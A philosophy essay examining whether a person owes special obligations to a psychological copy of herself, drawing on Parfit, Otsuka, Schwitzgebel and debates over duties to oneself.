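# Whether You Owe Special Care to a Copy of Yourself

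## Copies, special obligations and what the question asks

Most people believe that they owe more to some people than to others. A mother owes her own child meals and schooling that she does not owe the child next door, and a borrower owes money only to the lender. Philosophers call such duties special obligations. The question of whether anyone could have them towards a copy of herself draws on two older subjects, the ethics of partiality and the theory of personal identity. A copy is a separate being, made from information about a person (the original), that has much of the original's psychology. Nobody has yet copied a human being in this way.

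Suppose a scanner records the structure of fifty-year-old Ruth's brain without harming her, and a laboratory uses the recording to make a copy of her. The copy wakes with Ruth's pacifism and her habit of swimming in the morning. It loves her brother, and it asks where her father's watch is, because it remembers him winding it. Ruth is wearing the watch when she goes home.

The case has two versions. In the first, the copy is conscious and feels the lack when it misses the water. In the second, engineers train software on Ruth's letters, messages and recordings, without scanning her brain, until it talks as she does. The software produces sentences about missing the water, but we stipulate that it is not conscious. Software that imitates a real person is called a digital duplicate, and people can already make it.

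Philosophers have described cases similar to the conscious version. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines that a machine scans a man's brain and runs it on a computer, leaving the original man, BioDave, intact alongside a digital copy, DigiDave. Chalmers finds it natural to hold that DigiDave has some rights, but that Dave's possessions and friends go to BioDave. By that reasoning, Ruth keeps the watch. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man on Earth who talks by video to his Replica on Mars. The Replica loves the man's wife and intends to finish his book. The man has only days to live, which makes it tempting to think of the Replica as a way of carrying on. Ruth has decades ahead of her and needs no substitute, and what she and the copy owe each other could matter for years.

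### Four questions that people run together

- Does the copy have moral status?
- Is the copy Ruth?
- Does Ruth have reason to care what happens to it?
- Does Ruth owe it anything that other people do not?

A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. A dog has moral status, but the watch does not, even if Ruth would mind losing it. If a thing without experiences has no interests, as is commonly assumed, then the conscious copy has moral status and the digital duplicate does not.

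Theorists disagree about whether a copy running on a computer could be conscious. Chalmers contrasts biological theorists, who think that only living tissue can have experiences, with functionalists, who think that the right causal organisation is enough. He leans towards the functionalists. His main argument is a thought experiment in which silicon parts replace the neurons of a person called Dave one at a time, each doing exactly what the original neuron did. Dave's behaviour never changes. His consciousness must either vanish when a single neuron is replaced, fade while he insists that nothing is different, or remain. Chalmers thinks the last is by far the most plausible. A biological theorist can answer that Dave would insist on this whether or not his experience had faded, so his word is little evidence that it remains.

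This matters because a being must qualify for moral concern before anyone can owe it anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* points out. So in the second version of the case, Ruth owes the duplicate nothing. She may still owe her brother something that concerns the duplicate, such as not letting it phone him in her voice.

### Identity, connectedness and continuity

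"The same" has two senses. Things are numerically identical if they are one and the same thing, and qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike. Parfit gives the example of two white billiard balls, which are qualitatively but not numerically identical. If you paint one red, it no longer looks as it did, but it is still the same ball. Ruth and her copy are like the two white balls, so if Ruth stubs her toe, the copy feels nothing.

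Two more terms describe how one mind can follow on from another. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an intention that someone later carries out, or a lasting belief or character trait. It comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes a volunteer who receives another person's memory of walking in Antarctica. That single link is not nearly enough to turn the volunteer into the walker.

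Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century story of the brave officer, an objection to John Locke's theory that memory makes a person the same over time, shows how continuity differs from direct connection. A boy of ten steals apples. At forty, now an officer, he captures an enemy standard and remembers stealing the apples. At eighty, a retired general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the apples. The general has no direct memory of the theft, but a chain of memories connects him to the boy through the officer.

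On the evening after the scan, both Ruth and the copy are psychologically continuous with the woman who lay down in the machine that morning. Some philosophers would call this fission, the division of one person into two. Neither is an earlier stage of the other. They share a remembered past and a present likeness, but the likeness can fade. In ten years the copy may be a keen cyclist who no longer believes in pacifism, and it will still be psychologically continuous with the woman who was scanned.

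Many philosophers hold that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time, provided that only one candidate has it. They add the proviso because identity cannot branch. If the copy and the woman who went home were both the woman who lay down, they would be the same person as each other, but only one of them is wearing the watch. Others hold that identity depends on the continued life of the organism or the brain. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological theory and 17 per cent towards a biological one. Philosophers in these camps could disagree about whether the copy, the woman at home or neither is the Ruth of the day before. But hardly anyone would say that the copy is the woman now at home, and one can owe the other something as long as they are separate beings.

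Whether Ruth has reason to care about the copy is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a case in which surgeons are about to put your brain into somebody else's head, and the resulting person will be in terrible pain unless you or the other person pays beforehand. If you are both entirely selfish, which of you has a reason to pay seems to depend on which of you the resulting person will be. Some philosophers, most famously Parfit, think instead that continuity gives the reason, even without identity. If they are right, Ruth could have a self-interested reason, on the morning of the scan, to hope that the copy's life goes well.

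Such a reason would still not be a duty. Ruth has good reason to look after her teeth, but if she neglects them, it is hard to name anyone she has wronged. A person can also have a duty to someone he doesn't care about, as when a man owes money to a lender he detests.

### Special obligations and their grounds

A special obligation is a duty that a person owes to particular individuals because of her relation to them or her own past acts, beyond what she owes to everyone. A general duty is one she owes to anyone with the relevant moral status. The two are easy to confuse, because often only one person is in a position to perform a general duty. *Special Obligations* gives an example in which you see a man slip poison into the drink of the woman beside you at a bar. Your duty to warn her is general, because anyone who had seen the man would have the same duty, and you would have it towards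 anyone in her seat. In a second example, you have promised a friend to remind him, whenever he starts to drink, that he has given up alcohol for Lent. You have a special obligation to remind him because you promised, though other customers who made no such promise may be just as well placed to do it.

We can apply the same test to Ruth by asking whether a stranger in her position, with her knowledge and means, would have the same duty. If the conscious copy's hardware overheats while Ruth is alone in the building, she must call for help, and so must a stranger in her place. The prohibitions on killing and torture also apply to strangers. *Duties of special relationship* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) distinguishes constraints against torturing or unjustly killing anyone from duties of relationship, which are owed only to the people in the relationship. A conscious copy therefore has a good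 deal of protection that doesn't depend on its relationship to Ruth. She may be unusually good at comforting it because she knows what it is missing, but that only makes her the best person to carry out a duty that others also have.

Pettit and Goodin (1986), in *The Possibility of Special Duties*, trace special duties to who the agents are, how they are linked to others, and what they have done. The usual proposed sources are a promise, causal responsibility and a relationship.

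Promises are the least controversial source of special obligations. A woman who tells a friend that she will drive him to the airport owes him the lift. Voluntarists hold that people take on every special obligation by some voluntary act. Why promises bind is less clear. Jeske (2014), in an earlier version of *Special Obligations*, considers whether they bind because they raise expectations, and objects that a promise seems to bind even when the person who receives it never expected the promiser to keep it. If Ruth tells the copy that she will pay for its upkeep, she owes it the money, as she would owe a stranger. A vow she made before the scan is an odder case, because no copy existed to receive it, although the copy now remembers making it.

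Causing something can make you responsible for it even if you never agreed to be. A man whose dog digs up the neighbour's flower bed has to repair it, though anyone with a spade could do so. Parents are the standard example on a larger scale. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *Our Moral Duties to Artificial Intelligences*, applies this idea to the makers of conscious machines, on the principle that people have a special obligation to clean up messes they helped make. Ruth's share of the responsibility depends on how the copy came about. She agreed to the scan, and the laboratory built the copy. If the laboratory had scanned her in her sleep, she would have had no part in making it.

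The last candidate is a relationship. A son visits his mother in hospital although he never agreed to be her son and there are lonelier patients on the ward. Reductionists explain his duty by a principle that applies to everybody, such as showing gratitude or protecting people who depend on us. Non-reductionists, now the majority according to *Special Obligations*, think the relationship itself creates the duty. An intermediate view is that the mother's loneliness gives anyone a reason to visit, and being her son makes his reason strong enough to be an obligation.

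When the copy wakes, it remembers fifty years of Ruth's life, but the two have never spent any time together. They might become friends, and would then have whatever duties friends have. Likeness alone is not among the usual grounds for special obligations. However, Jeske reports a proposal, which she associates with the philosopher David Brink, that shared psychology with the right causal history could be one.

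All special obligations face two objections, which *Special Obligations* takes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. One comes from the person who bears the burden, who can ask why she should owe more merely because of a relation she never chose. The other comes from outsiders, who get less. When Ruth spends money on the copy's electricity, she can't give that money to a hungry stranger. Defenders reply that a special obligation is one consideration, which the stranger's need can outweigh.

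### What Ruth might have to do

Ruth might have a duty to leave the copy alone, a duty to maintain it, or both. A duty to leave it alone would forbid her from wiping it or editing out its pacifism to make it more agreeable, while a duty to maintain it would cost her money every month. The same distinction applies to ordinary property. You may not smash your neighbour's piano, but you need not pay to have it tuned. If the copy has moral status, everyone probably has a duty to leave it alone, so a special obligation would make a difference to whether Ruth has to pay for its upkeep.

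Keeping the copy going is also different from preserving its traits. Ruth could fund the copy for a century and watch it lose interest in swimming. Anyone who claims that she must preserve the habit would have to show that someone is entitled to its preservation and would be wronged if she ignored that entitlement. They would also have to identify who holds it.

Permission to favour someone is weaker than a requirement to do so. Scheffler has argued that morality leaves people some room to depart from strict impartiality, and many who doubt that we have special obligations would still let Ruth spend her savings on the copy when a stranger needs them slightly more. If she is only permitted to do this, she can decline without wronging the copy, which she could not do if she were required to help it.

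### The two opposed views

On one view, sharing your values, habits and attachments gives a copy no greater claim on you than any other being of the same moral status has, and gives nobody a duty to preserve those traits. Panickssery expresses a related view in *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, which argues against people who would welcome artificial intelligence as a replacement for humanity. She prefers her family to "randomly-sampled people with similar traits", and she would not have her relatives replaced by smarter and kinder people. She is loyal to particular individuals, and that loyalty does not extend to strangers just because they resemble them. She presents this as a preference and makes no claim about what anyone owes.

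The opposing view is that a being that comes from you and shares your values is like your child or heir, so you owe it the same care, including help in carrying on what it got from you. Schwitzgebel defends part of this view. He argues that the makers of a conscious artificial being have a duty to see that it flourishes, and that they owe it more than they would owe a human stranger with the same capacities. His reasons are that they made it and control its circumstances and its mind. These reasons would apply equally to a being that shared none of its makers' values.

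## Whether sharing your mind gives a copy a claim on you

Schwitzgebel's reasons for special care concern who made an artificial being and who controls it. Anyone who thinks that Ruth owes her copy more because it shares her pacifism and loves her brother needs a different reason. The argument that no such reason exists has four premises:

1. Copying Ruth gives the copy traits like hers.
2. Likeness alone grounds no special obligation. If a stranger matched Ruth by chance, she would owe that stranger nothing extra.
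3. Copying adds only a causal history: the copy has these traits because Ruth had them.
4. That history gives nobody a claim to have the traits continued.

The argument is meant to show that copying Ruth gives no one a right to have her traits continue. Premise 1 is true of any good copy. Premise 4 depends largely on what people owe to those they bring into existence, a question that would arise even if the two minds were nothing alike. Sharing a mind is relevant to the claims about likeness and causal history.

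### A stranger who matches by chance

Suppose a woman in Lisbon wakes up tomorrow with Ruth's pacifism, a longing to swim before breakfast and a vivid impression of a man winding a watch. She has never met Ruth or Ruth's father, nobody has scanned Ruth, and the match is a coincidence. If the woman falls behind with her rent, Ruth may feel sorry for her, but it is hard to see why Ruth should have to pay it when the woman's neighbours do not. Less perfect matches are common, as among pacifists who swim in the morning, and they do not oblige people to pay each other's rent.

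People do favour those who resemble them, but the resemblance itself may not be the reason. A pacifist may give money to other pacifists because she thinks they do good, but that reason applies to every pacifist and doesn't single out a copy. Members of a church support each other, but they have usually joined it and worshipped together, which may explain their support. Identical twins who grew up apart are a harder case, since many people would expect them to help each other if they met. But the same people would probably expect this of brothers who looked and thought nothing alike, which suggests kinship explains the expectation.

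Likeness alone therefore seems a poor reason to owe a copy special care. But the argument has a gap, because two things that create no obligation separately may create one together. An actor who speaks the words of a promise on stage has promised nothing, and neither has a man who silently intends to help his sister move house. If the man says the words to her and means them, he is obliged to help. Likeness and causal history might combine in the same way. The copy seems to remember the watch because Ruth saw her father wind it and the scanner recorded the trace this left in her brain. The woman in Lisbon has a matching impression that did not come from Ruth's experience.

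Links like this one make the copy psychologically continuous with the woman who was scanned, so a defender of the copy should object to the word "only" in premise 3. The causal history that copying adds turns mere likeness into continuity, which might matter a great deal.

### What matters in survival

Philosophers discuss this as the question of what matters in survival. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit uses that phrase for whatever gives us a reason for special concern about our own future, including anticipation and dread, rather than for what makes a life good. He imagines a man who would choose severe pain on any other day over mild pain on a Tuesday. The man is irrational, because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it more. Parfit then asks whether the fact that a pain will be mine is a better reason. Most people think it is, but Parfit thinks psychological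 continuity and connectedness matter more than identity does.

Parfit's argument starts from the claim that being the same person over time just consists in other facts, about bodies and minds. He holds that if one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter in themselves. Suppose a man is partly paralysed, his identical twin is dying of a brain disease, and surgeons could graft the man's head onto his twin's healthy body. Some philosophers believe that a person goes where most of his body goes, so they would say that the man will die and his twin will wake up mistaken about who he is. Parfit thinks the man should have the operation anyway. He argues that if the person who wakes is not the man, that is only because the body below the neck, including the heart and lungs, is new, and nobody would mind that very much for its own sake.

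The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that small facts can matter because of the larger fact they make up. If everything consists in facts about particles, he adds, and no fact about particles matters by itself, then Parfit's argument would prove that nothing matters. Parfit replies that his argument concerns a closer relation than the one between particles and people. Someone who understood the word "person" and knew all about a person's physical and psychological continuity could work out the facts about identity, but someone who knew only how the particles moved could not work out what we need to know about people. This reply avoids the absurd result, but Parfit's argument still depends on the claim that identity is nothing over and above these continuities.

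Richard Swinburne rejects that claim. He believes that identity is a fact separate from any continuity of brain or character, and that without such a fact we should be indifferent to whether we live or die. "In itself surely such continuity has no value," he writes. If he is right, the copy's continuity with Ruth gives her no more reason to care about it than about the woman in Lisbon.

In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) suggested an explanation for this remark. To people who believe in a "further fact" of identity, continuity looks trivial by comparison, as the moon looks faint by day. If the further fact is an illusion, continuity may be what matters most. He added that continuity must matter to some extent on any view, because without memory and intention we could not plan or even think.

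Two years later, in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit called this last point a bad reply. Swinburne can agree that memory and intention are very important when the further fact is also present, but deny that they give any reason for special concern without it. He can also reject the comparison with the moon, since a bright moon does not turn night into day. Parfit concluded that two positions were defensible, and he knew of no argument that refuted either. The Extreme Claim is that if there is no further fact, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures, while the Moderate Claim is that continuity and connectedness give us such a reason.

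Parfit also gave up a defence of the Moderate Claim that people might want to use on behalf of a copy. The defence is that a mother has reason to be specially concerned about her children, although she is not identical to them, so it seems that relations other than identity can give such reasons. An extremist can ask why the mother should care now about what will happen to her daughter next year. If the answer is that the daughter cares about it, the extremist can ask why the daughter should care now about her own next year, which was the original question. Parfit grants that this reply has some force. He adds that a parent's concern has a different quality from concern for oneself, because a father does not anticipate feeling his daughter's future pain, even if it distresses him more than his own.

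Anyone who uses Swinburne's remark to argue against the copy's claim must therefore either defend the existence of the further fact or accept that Ruth has no special reason to save for her own old age. Many people would rather accept that continuity has some value, but this implies only that Ruth may have a reason to care about the copy.

### The Branch-Line Case

Parfit tests his view on what he calls the Branch-Line Case, in which a scanner records a man's body and leaves it intact but damages his heart. The dying man talks by video to his Replica on Mars. Parfit thinks the man's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would think they are almost as bad as ordinary death.

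One reason this is hard to accept is that the Replica continues the man as he was that morning and will never remember anything the man does afterwards. Parfit compares this to taking a sleeping pill that erases memories of the time just before sleep. A man who took one nearly an hour ago will wake tomorrow with no memory of the past half-hour. If he solves a problem now, he has to leave himself a letter about it, as he would for another person. Parfit had taken such pills and once found such a letter under his razor. But we would not say that the man writing the letter is about to die.

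The other feature is that the two lives overlap. Parfit imagines dividing his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam, so that he has two streams of thought, each unaware of what is in the other. To communicate, he would have to write a note with one hand and pass it to the other. He thinks both streams could still be his, so the fact that the man on Earth can't feel what the Replica feels does not alone make the Replica a stranger.

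Parfit admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. The man has to direct his concern back to the moment of the scan and then forward along the other life, which is difficult. The length of the overlap also matters. If the Replica had lived its own life for forty years, Parfit says, the man's relation to it would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival.

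Ruth is healthy, so her overlap with the copy could last for decades. Parfit's argument applies most easily to her on the morning of the scan, when she can look ahead to two lives that both continue hers. It applies less well a year later. Parfit describes imaginary people who reproduce by dividing and who all descend from a woman called Eve. Two people on different branches of this family are each psychologically continuous with Eve but not with each other. Ruth and her copy are also on different branches after the scan.

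A defender of the copy could answer that if Ruth took on an obligation on the morning of the scan, she still has it that evening, just as she would still have a debt. But the copy is also continuous with the woman Ruth was that morning. If obligations pass down with continuity, the copy has this one too, and owes Ruth whatever Ruth owes it. Mutual obligations might suit a pair of friends, but they fit badly with the idea that the copy is like Ruth's child, because a small child does not owe its mother upkeep in return.

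Continuity can also set people against each other. Parfit considers a man who divides into two, and supposes that some further fact makes him one of them. He might rationally hope that the other soon dies, because both love the same woman and she may not be able to tell which of them she knew. Ruth and the copy likewise have one brother between them. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit credits the philosopher Michael Woods with the related thought that division may be unwelcome because it brings too much, not because anything is missing. Parfit accepts this as a reason to think that division is not quite as good as ordinary survival. He compares it to being married twice, which may not be quite as good as being married once but is hardly the same as staying single.

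### Projects and friends

In *The Importance of Being Identical* (1976), John Perry agrees with Parfit that identity matters only because of other relations that usually come with it. As Parfit reports the argument, we have some reason to prevent anyone's pain, and I seem to gain an extra reason if I learn that the person in pain will be me. Perry finds that if identity just consists in continuity, nothing justifies this extra reason unless the pain would interfere with projects I have now.

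Suppose Ruth is halfway through a history of the conscientious objectors in her town. She wants to be well next year because she wants to finish the book and nobody else will. A replica with her notes and intentions could finish it too. This helps explain how Perry can hold that a replica would not be the original person and that being replicated is as good as surviving.

Perry's view explains some kinds of self-concern better than others. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, distinguishes direct concern, such as the dread of pain, from derivative concern, such as wanting to stay active to achieve something or protect the people we love. Projects explain derivative concern, but they don't obviously explain Ruth's dread of the dentist, which she would feel even if the treatment had no effect on the book.

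Shared projects are also a poor basis for a claim by the copy. Parfit observes that a selfish person who cared about a replica only because it could finish his book might regard it as a mere instrument. If the replica were in pain but kept writing, he would have no special reason to mind. Ruth can also finish the book herself. If the copy stops studying conscientious objectors and takes up cycling, her reason to support it disappears, although it needs electricity as much as before. While the book is unfinished, she has a reason to want the copy to stay interested in pacifism, but that reason comes from what she wants, and she wrongs nobody if she gives up the book too.

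Jennifer Whiting and David Brink hold that friends and other intimates can be related to us in much the same way as our own future selves. Friends talk and make plans together, and over the years each forms beliefs and aims because of the other. Links of this kind connect the stages of a single life and can, to a lesser degree, connect two lives. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her essays, *First, Second, and Other Selves*, Whiting argues, for example, that a willingness to distrust is part of a healthy relationship both with a friend and with oneself.

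This gives the copy a stronger claim, because most people think they owe something special to their friends. If a friend resembles a future self, and the copy resembles one even more closely, perhaps Ruth owes the copy at least as much as she owes a friend. The proposal Jeske associates with Brink, that shared psychology with the right causal history could create a special obligation, would support the same conclusion.

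Friendship, however, involves ongoing influence in both directions. Ruth and her copy are linked only because each inherited her psychology from the woman who was scanned one morning. Unless the two start talking, nothing Ruth learns or decides afterwards will affect the copy. If shared psychology grounds an obligation between them, that basis is strongest when the copy first wakes and weakens as they grow apart. Friends also don't have to preserve each other's habits. If a friend persuaded Ruth to take up swimming, she can give it up without wronging the friend.

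### Becoming someone and being replaced

So far we have granted that a scanner can preserve what matters. Otsuka (2017) denies this in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, although he agrees with Parfit that we can have reason to dread the pain of someone who is not us.

Otsuka starts with a case of fission. Surgeons move each half of your brain into the empty skull of a different identical sibling, and two people wake up. They can't both be you, and neither has a better claim to be you than the other, so Otsuka concludes that you have ceased to exist. He argues that if someone were going to torture these two people, you should still dread it as you would dread your own torture. He first imagines that surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of your brain but leave both in your head, and someone then prods your legs with hot irons. You would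 dread that. If you learned that the surgeons would also quickly move the halves into separate bodies before the prodding began, he argues, it would not be sensible for your dread to vanish.

Otsuka then imagines a machine that scans your body, vaporises it and builds two replicas from new matter. He thinks you would fear being vaporised but would not dread a replica's torture as if it were going to be yours. If you heard that a replica was going to spend the evening with a film star you had longed for all your life, he thinks you would feel envy and try to persuade the scientists to wait a few hours.

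Otsuka distinguishes fission, in which you become somebody else, from replication, in which somebody else replaces you. When an amoeba splits, it ceases to exist and its parts form two new amoebas, which philosophers call a substantial change. You become another person in this sense only if a part of you continues as a part of that person, and Otsuka adds that this part must support your mind. If scientists froze you, took out your atoms one by one and used them to build a replica, you would have no reason to dread its pain as you dread your own, even if you had in some sense become it.

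He calls the concern you feel for yourself, or for someone you will become, "substance-connected", and concern for anyone else "substance-detached". Substance-detached concern need not be weaker. A mother may prefer to be tortured herself if that would spare her child, but her fear for her child is different in kind from her fear for herself.

Ruth keeps her whole brain, so she has not become the copy or been replaced by it. On Otsuka's view, she should not look forward to the copy's pleasures or dread its headaches as if they were her own. She can still worry about it as a mother worries about her child, and parents owe their children a great deal without becoming them. Otsuka's distinction therefore rules out the argument that Ruth must look after the copy because its future is in effect hers, but it does not show that she owes the copy nothing.

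The distinction is only as strong as the intuitions about replicas behind it, and not everyone shares them. Otsuka acknowledges that Parfit set out to revise such intuitions. Parfit says that if artificial eyes gave a blind woman sight exactly like anyone else's, it would be implausible to reject them because they are not the normal cause of sight. He thinks the same about a scanner that transmits a mind. He allows at most a mild preference for keeping one's own brain, like the wish to keep one's original wedding ring. Otsuka answers with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which surgeons will erase all your memories and change your whole personality, and you will then wake up in extreme pain. It seems reasonable to dread that pain even though no psychological connection survives the operation. If so, psychological continuity can't be the only thing that justifies dread.

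Parfit's comparison with artificial eyes also raises a problem for the copy's claim. If only the effect matters, it is unclear why there has to be a cause at all. The woman in Lisbon has the same memories and convictions as the copy, as far as either can tell. Someone who is sure that Ruth owes this woman nothing would then have grounds for thinking that Ruth owes the copy nothing either. A defender of the copy can reply that the copy remembers something only if the information came from Ruth, but that it can come by any route. This is consistent, but it gives some weight to causes. Otsuka can then ask why a route through a machine should count for as much as a piece of living brain.

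### Degrees of connectedness

Suppose, despite Otsuka's objection, that connections matter whatever causes them. Connectedness comes in degrees, so we can compare Ruth's relation to her copy with her relation to herself in old age. Imagine that on the morning of the scan, when she is fifty, Ruth lists a hundred things about her mind that she would like to keep. The table gives invented figures for how many remain in the copy when it is a week old and in Ruth when she is eighty.

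| What Ruth lists at fifty | Number listed | Remaining in the week-old copy | Remaining in Ruth at eighty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories of particular events | 40 | 39 | 12 |
| Plans | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Attachments to people | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Convictions and habits | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 97 | 35 |

By this count, Ruth on that morning is much more closely connected to the copy than to herself in old age. The count is crude, since it gives the memory of a bus journey as much weight as her love for her brother. It also compares the copy when it is new with Ruth when she is old. A week after the scan, Ruth herself will still have nearly all of the hundred, so the copy is no closer to her than she will be then. Thirty years later, the copy may have kept no more of them than she has.

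In 1982 Parfit proposed that it is not irrational to give an important relation less weight where it is weaker. He used this principle against the view that a rational person must care equally about every part of her future. If the principle is right, Ruth can rationally care less about herself at eighty than about herself next week. If it also makes no difference whether a brain or a scanner carries the connections, she can rationally care less about herself at eighty than about the week-old copy, and use some of her pension savings to pay the copy's electricity bill.

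An obvious objection is that all of Ruth's future is equally hers. Parfit agrees, but thinks this is too trivial to settle anything. All of a person's relatives are equally his relatives, including the birds outside his window, since all animals share ancestors. But if he leaves most of his money to his children, this doesn't entitle his cousins or the birds to equal shares.

Parfit's principle allows us to think a relation less important when it holds to a lesser degree. He distinguished it from the stronger principle that we are rationally required to do so, which he did not rely on and thought implausible for personal identity. Perhaps an actual life always has enough connectedness to make it reasonable to care equally about all of it. So Ruth can rationally care more about the copy than about her old age, or care about them equally. The copy can't use the principle to show that she cares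 too little about it.

Shelly Kagan objected that even the weaker principle can't be used against someone who thinks personal identity is an exception to it. Parfit accepted the objection in *Reasons and Persons* and illustrated it with marbles. If every marble drawn from a container has been white and the last one is black, we can't insist that it must be white because every marble is. He kept his conclusion by arguing instead that connectedness is one of the two relations that give us reason to care about our own futures, and that it can't be irrational to care less when one of our reasons is weaker. This still gives Ruth only permission to care less about her distant future.

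### From concern to obligation

Ruth could have a good reason to care about the copy without having a duty to it. If she ignores the copy, someone might say she has overlooked a future she had reason to care about. To say she has wronged the copy, we would have to show that she was required to care about it and that she owed this to the copy itself.

Parfit suggests a way of doing so, although he does not apply it to copies. He considers a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. If the boy has little connection to the old man he will become, it may not be irrational for him to care so little. Parfit thinks we should still criticise him, by calling what he does morally wrong. It might be wrong because it adds to the suffering in the world, which is bad whoever suffers. It might also be wrong because people have special obligations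 to those who stand in certain relations to them, such as their parents, pupils and patients, and a person's relation to his future self could create similar obligations.

A defender of the copy could build on this second explanation. If Ruth has special obligations to herself at eighty because of psychological continuity and connectedness, and the scanner preserves both, then on the morning of the scan she has the same obligations to the copy. This is an argument against premise 3, because copying would then add a relation that creates obligations, in addition to a causal history. But the boy's smoking may be wrong simply because of the suffering, in which case Ruth has a general duty to prevent suffering, which she also owes to the woman in Lisbon. Otsuka would deny that a scanner preserves the relation that matters. And many people doubt that people can wrong themselves, partly because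 they could always release themselves from the duty.

If a shared mind passes on moral relations, it should also pass on the unwelcome ones. In *A Response*, Parfit supposes that he committed a crime before the events of the Branch-Line Case, and that the police catch his Replica, Backup. The judge gives Backup a life sentence because he has all the normal psychological connections to the criminal. Backup protests that he didn't choose to resemble Parfit and can't deserve punishment for a crime committed before he existed. Most people would side with Backup. Parfit thinks this shows that they believe in a further fact of identity, which Backup lacks. If they gave up that belief but still thought that guilt required the further fact, they would have to conclude that nobody ever deserves punishment.

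In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit also allows the opposite view, that psychological continuity can carry guilt by itself. Someone who takes that view can consistently say that the copy inherits claims along with burdens. But suppose Ruth borrowed money from her brother a month before she was scanned and copied. If the copy can demand care because it shares her mind, her brother might reasonably ask it to help repay the loan. Anyone who thinks the copy inherits a claim to care but not the debt needs to explain the difference.

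Even if they can explain this, and Ruth owes the copy everything she owes her future self, she would not have to preserve its traits. The boy who smokes may wrong the old man he will become by giving him a painful disease, but not by losing interest in stamps. Ruth can stop swimming at sixty, or give up pacifism after reading a good book about it, without betraying the woman she will be at eighty. If the copy has the same standing as that woman, Ruth must not ruin its health or leave it to suffer, but she doesn't have to make sure it stays a pacifist or keeps its love of swimming.

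## Whether a duty to a copy is a duty to yourself

Oddly, the copy seems to have a better claim on Ruth if it is a separate person than if it is Ruth herself. If it is Ruth, anything she owes it is a duty to herself, and many philosophers doubt that such a duty could bind her, since she could cancel it whenever she liked. She can't cancel the claims of someone else, just as she can't forgive a loan that her neighbour made.

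Ruth may accept that the copy is someone else and still feel that she has the right to decide what happens to its life. She may feel this especially on the morning of the scan, when she signs the laboratory's forms and no copy exists to object.

### Singer's objection

The doubt about duties to oneself goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, and the philosopher Marcus Singer gave it its modern form in 1959. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out his three premises:

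1. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against her.
2. Anyone who has a right against someone can give it up, which releases that person from the duty.
3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.

If Ruth owed herself five dollars, she would have a right to the money and could waive that right, releasing herself from the debt. Premise 3 rules this out, so Singer concludes that she never owed the money. Hobbes had written that "he is free, that can be free when he will," making the same point about a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him.

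The objection doesn't apply to duties that merely concern oneself. If Ruth promises her brother that she will give up smoking, the duty concerns her lungs, but she owes it to him and only he can release her. So even if the copy were Ruth, she might have a duty to her brother not to delete it, but she could not owe that duty to the copy. This is hard to believe when the copy is begging her not to delete it, and anyone who rejects it must deny either that the copy is Ruth or that Singer is right.

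### Duties that nobody can waive

Many of Singer's critics, following Kant, reply that the person owed a duty can't always waive it. A lender can forgive a debt, but your neighbours can't release you from the duty to care about them, because you owe it to them simply because they matter, and they can't choose to stop mattering. Perhaps what we owe ourselves is like that. Muñoz (2020), in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, objects that nobody can demand or enforce such a duty, which makes it more like advice. If Ruth's copy relied on such a duty, it could remind her to value herself, but it could not demand that she pay for its electricity.

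Another critic, Daniel Kading, points out that a man who makes a promise to a dying friend must still keep it after the friend dies and can no longer release him. Muñoz answers that this has little to do with ordinary duties to oneself, because nobody makes promises to her own dead self. Kading's case is closer to Ruth's situation on the morning of the scan, when the copy can't release her from anything because it doesn't exist yet.

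Paul Schofield offers a more general reason why some duties to oneself might bind. Our wants, feelings and interests change over time, and he calls the set we have at a given time a perspective. A young smoker can't yet consent from the perspective she will have as an old woman with lung cancer, so he thinks she owes it to herself not to cause the cancer. If Schofield is right, it makes little difference whether the copy is Ruth. When she signs the forms, she can't take up the perspective from which the copy will object a week later, so she can't waive its claim in either case.

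Muñoz thinks this forbids too much. A patient who agrees to have her wisdom teeth out can't yet take up the perspective of the groggy woman in the dentist's chair, but she does nothing wrong by agreeing. This is a good objection to Schofield's general theory, but it does little to justify deleting the copy, because the patient will be glad of the operation a month later and the copy gets nothing in return.

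### Duties that bind until someone waives them

Muñoz himself rejects premise 3. He borrows a reply to Hobbes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that a law binds the sovereign until he repeals it. In the same way, ropes can hold a prisoner who keeps still even if they would fall off at his slightest movement.

To test Hobbes's remark, Muñoz translates it into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊ means "it is permissible that", the remark becomes:

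◊◊p → ◊p

This means that if you may make an act permissible, then the act is already permissible. Muñoz's counterexample is his neighbour Carol's bicycle. He may ask to borrow it, and if she agrees, he may ride it to work. But if he hasn't asked, he may not ride it, so the principle is false.

A harder problem is that a duty you can drop at will seems to give you no reason to do what it requires. Muñoz accepts this and says that some duties to other people are the same. Suppose he has promised a friend a lift from the airport and knows that she would happily make other arrangements. The promise gives him a reason not to leave her stranded but no reason to drive there, because he could ring her instead. He thinks a real reason against doing something must still apply even if you decide to do it. Ruth's duty not to bruise her own arm fails this test, because it lapses as soon as she decides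 to bruise it. Schofield replies that we might as well say it was never a duty.

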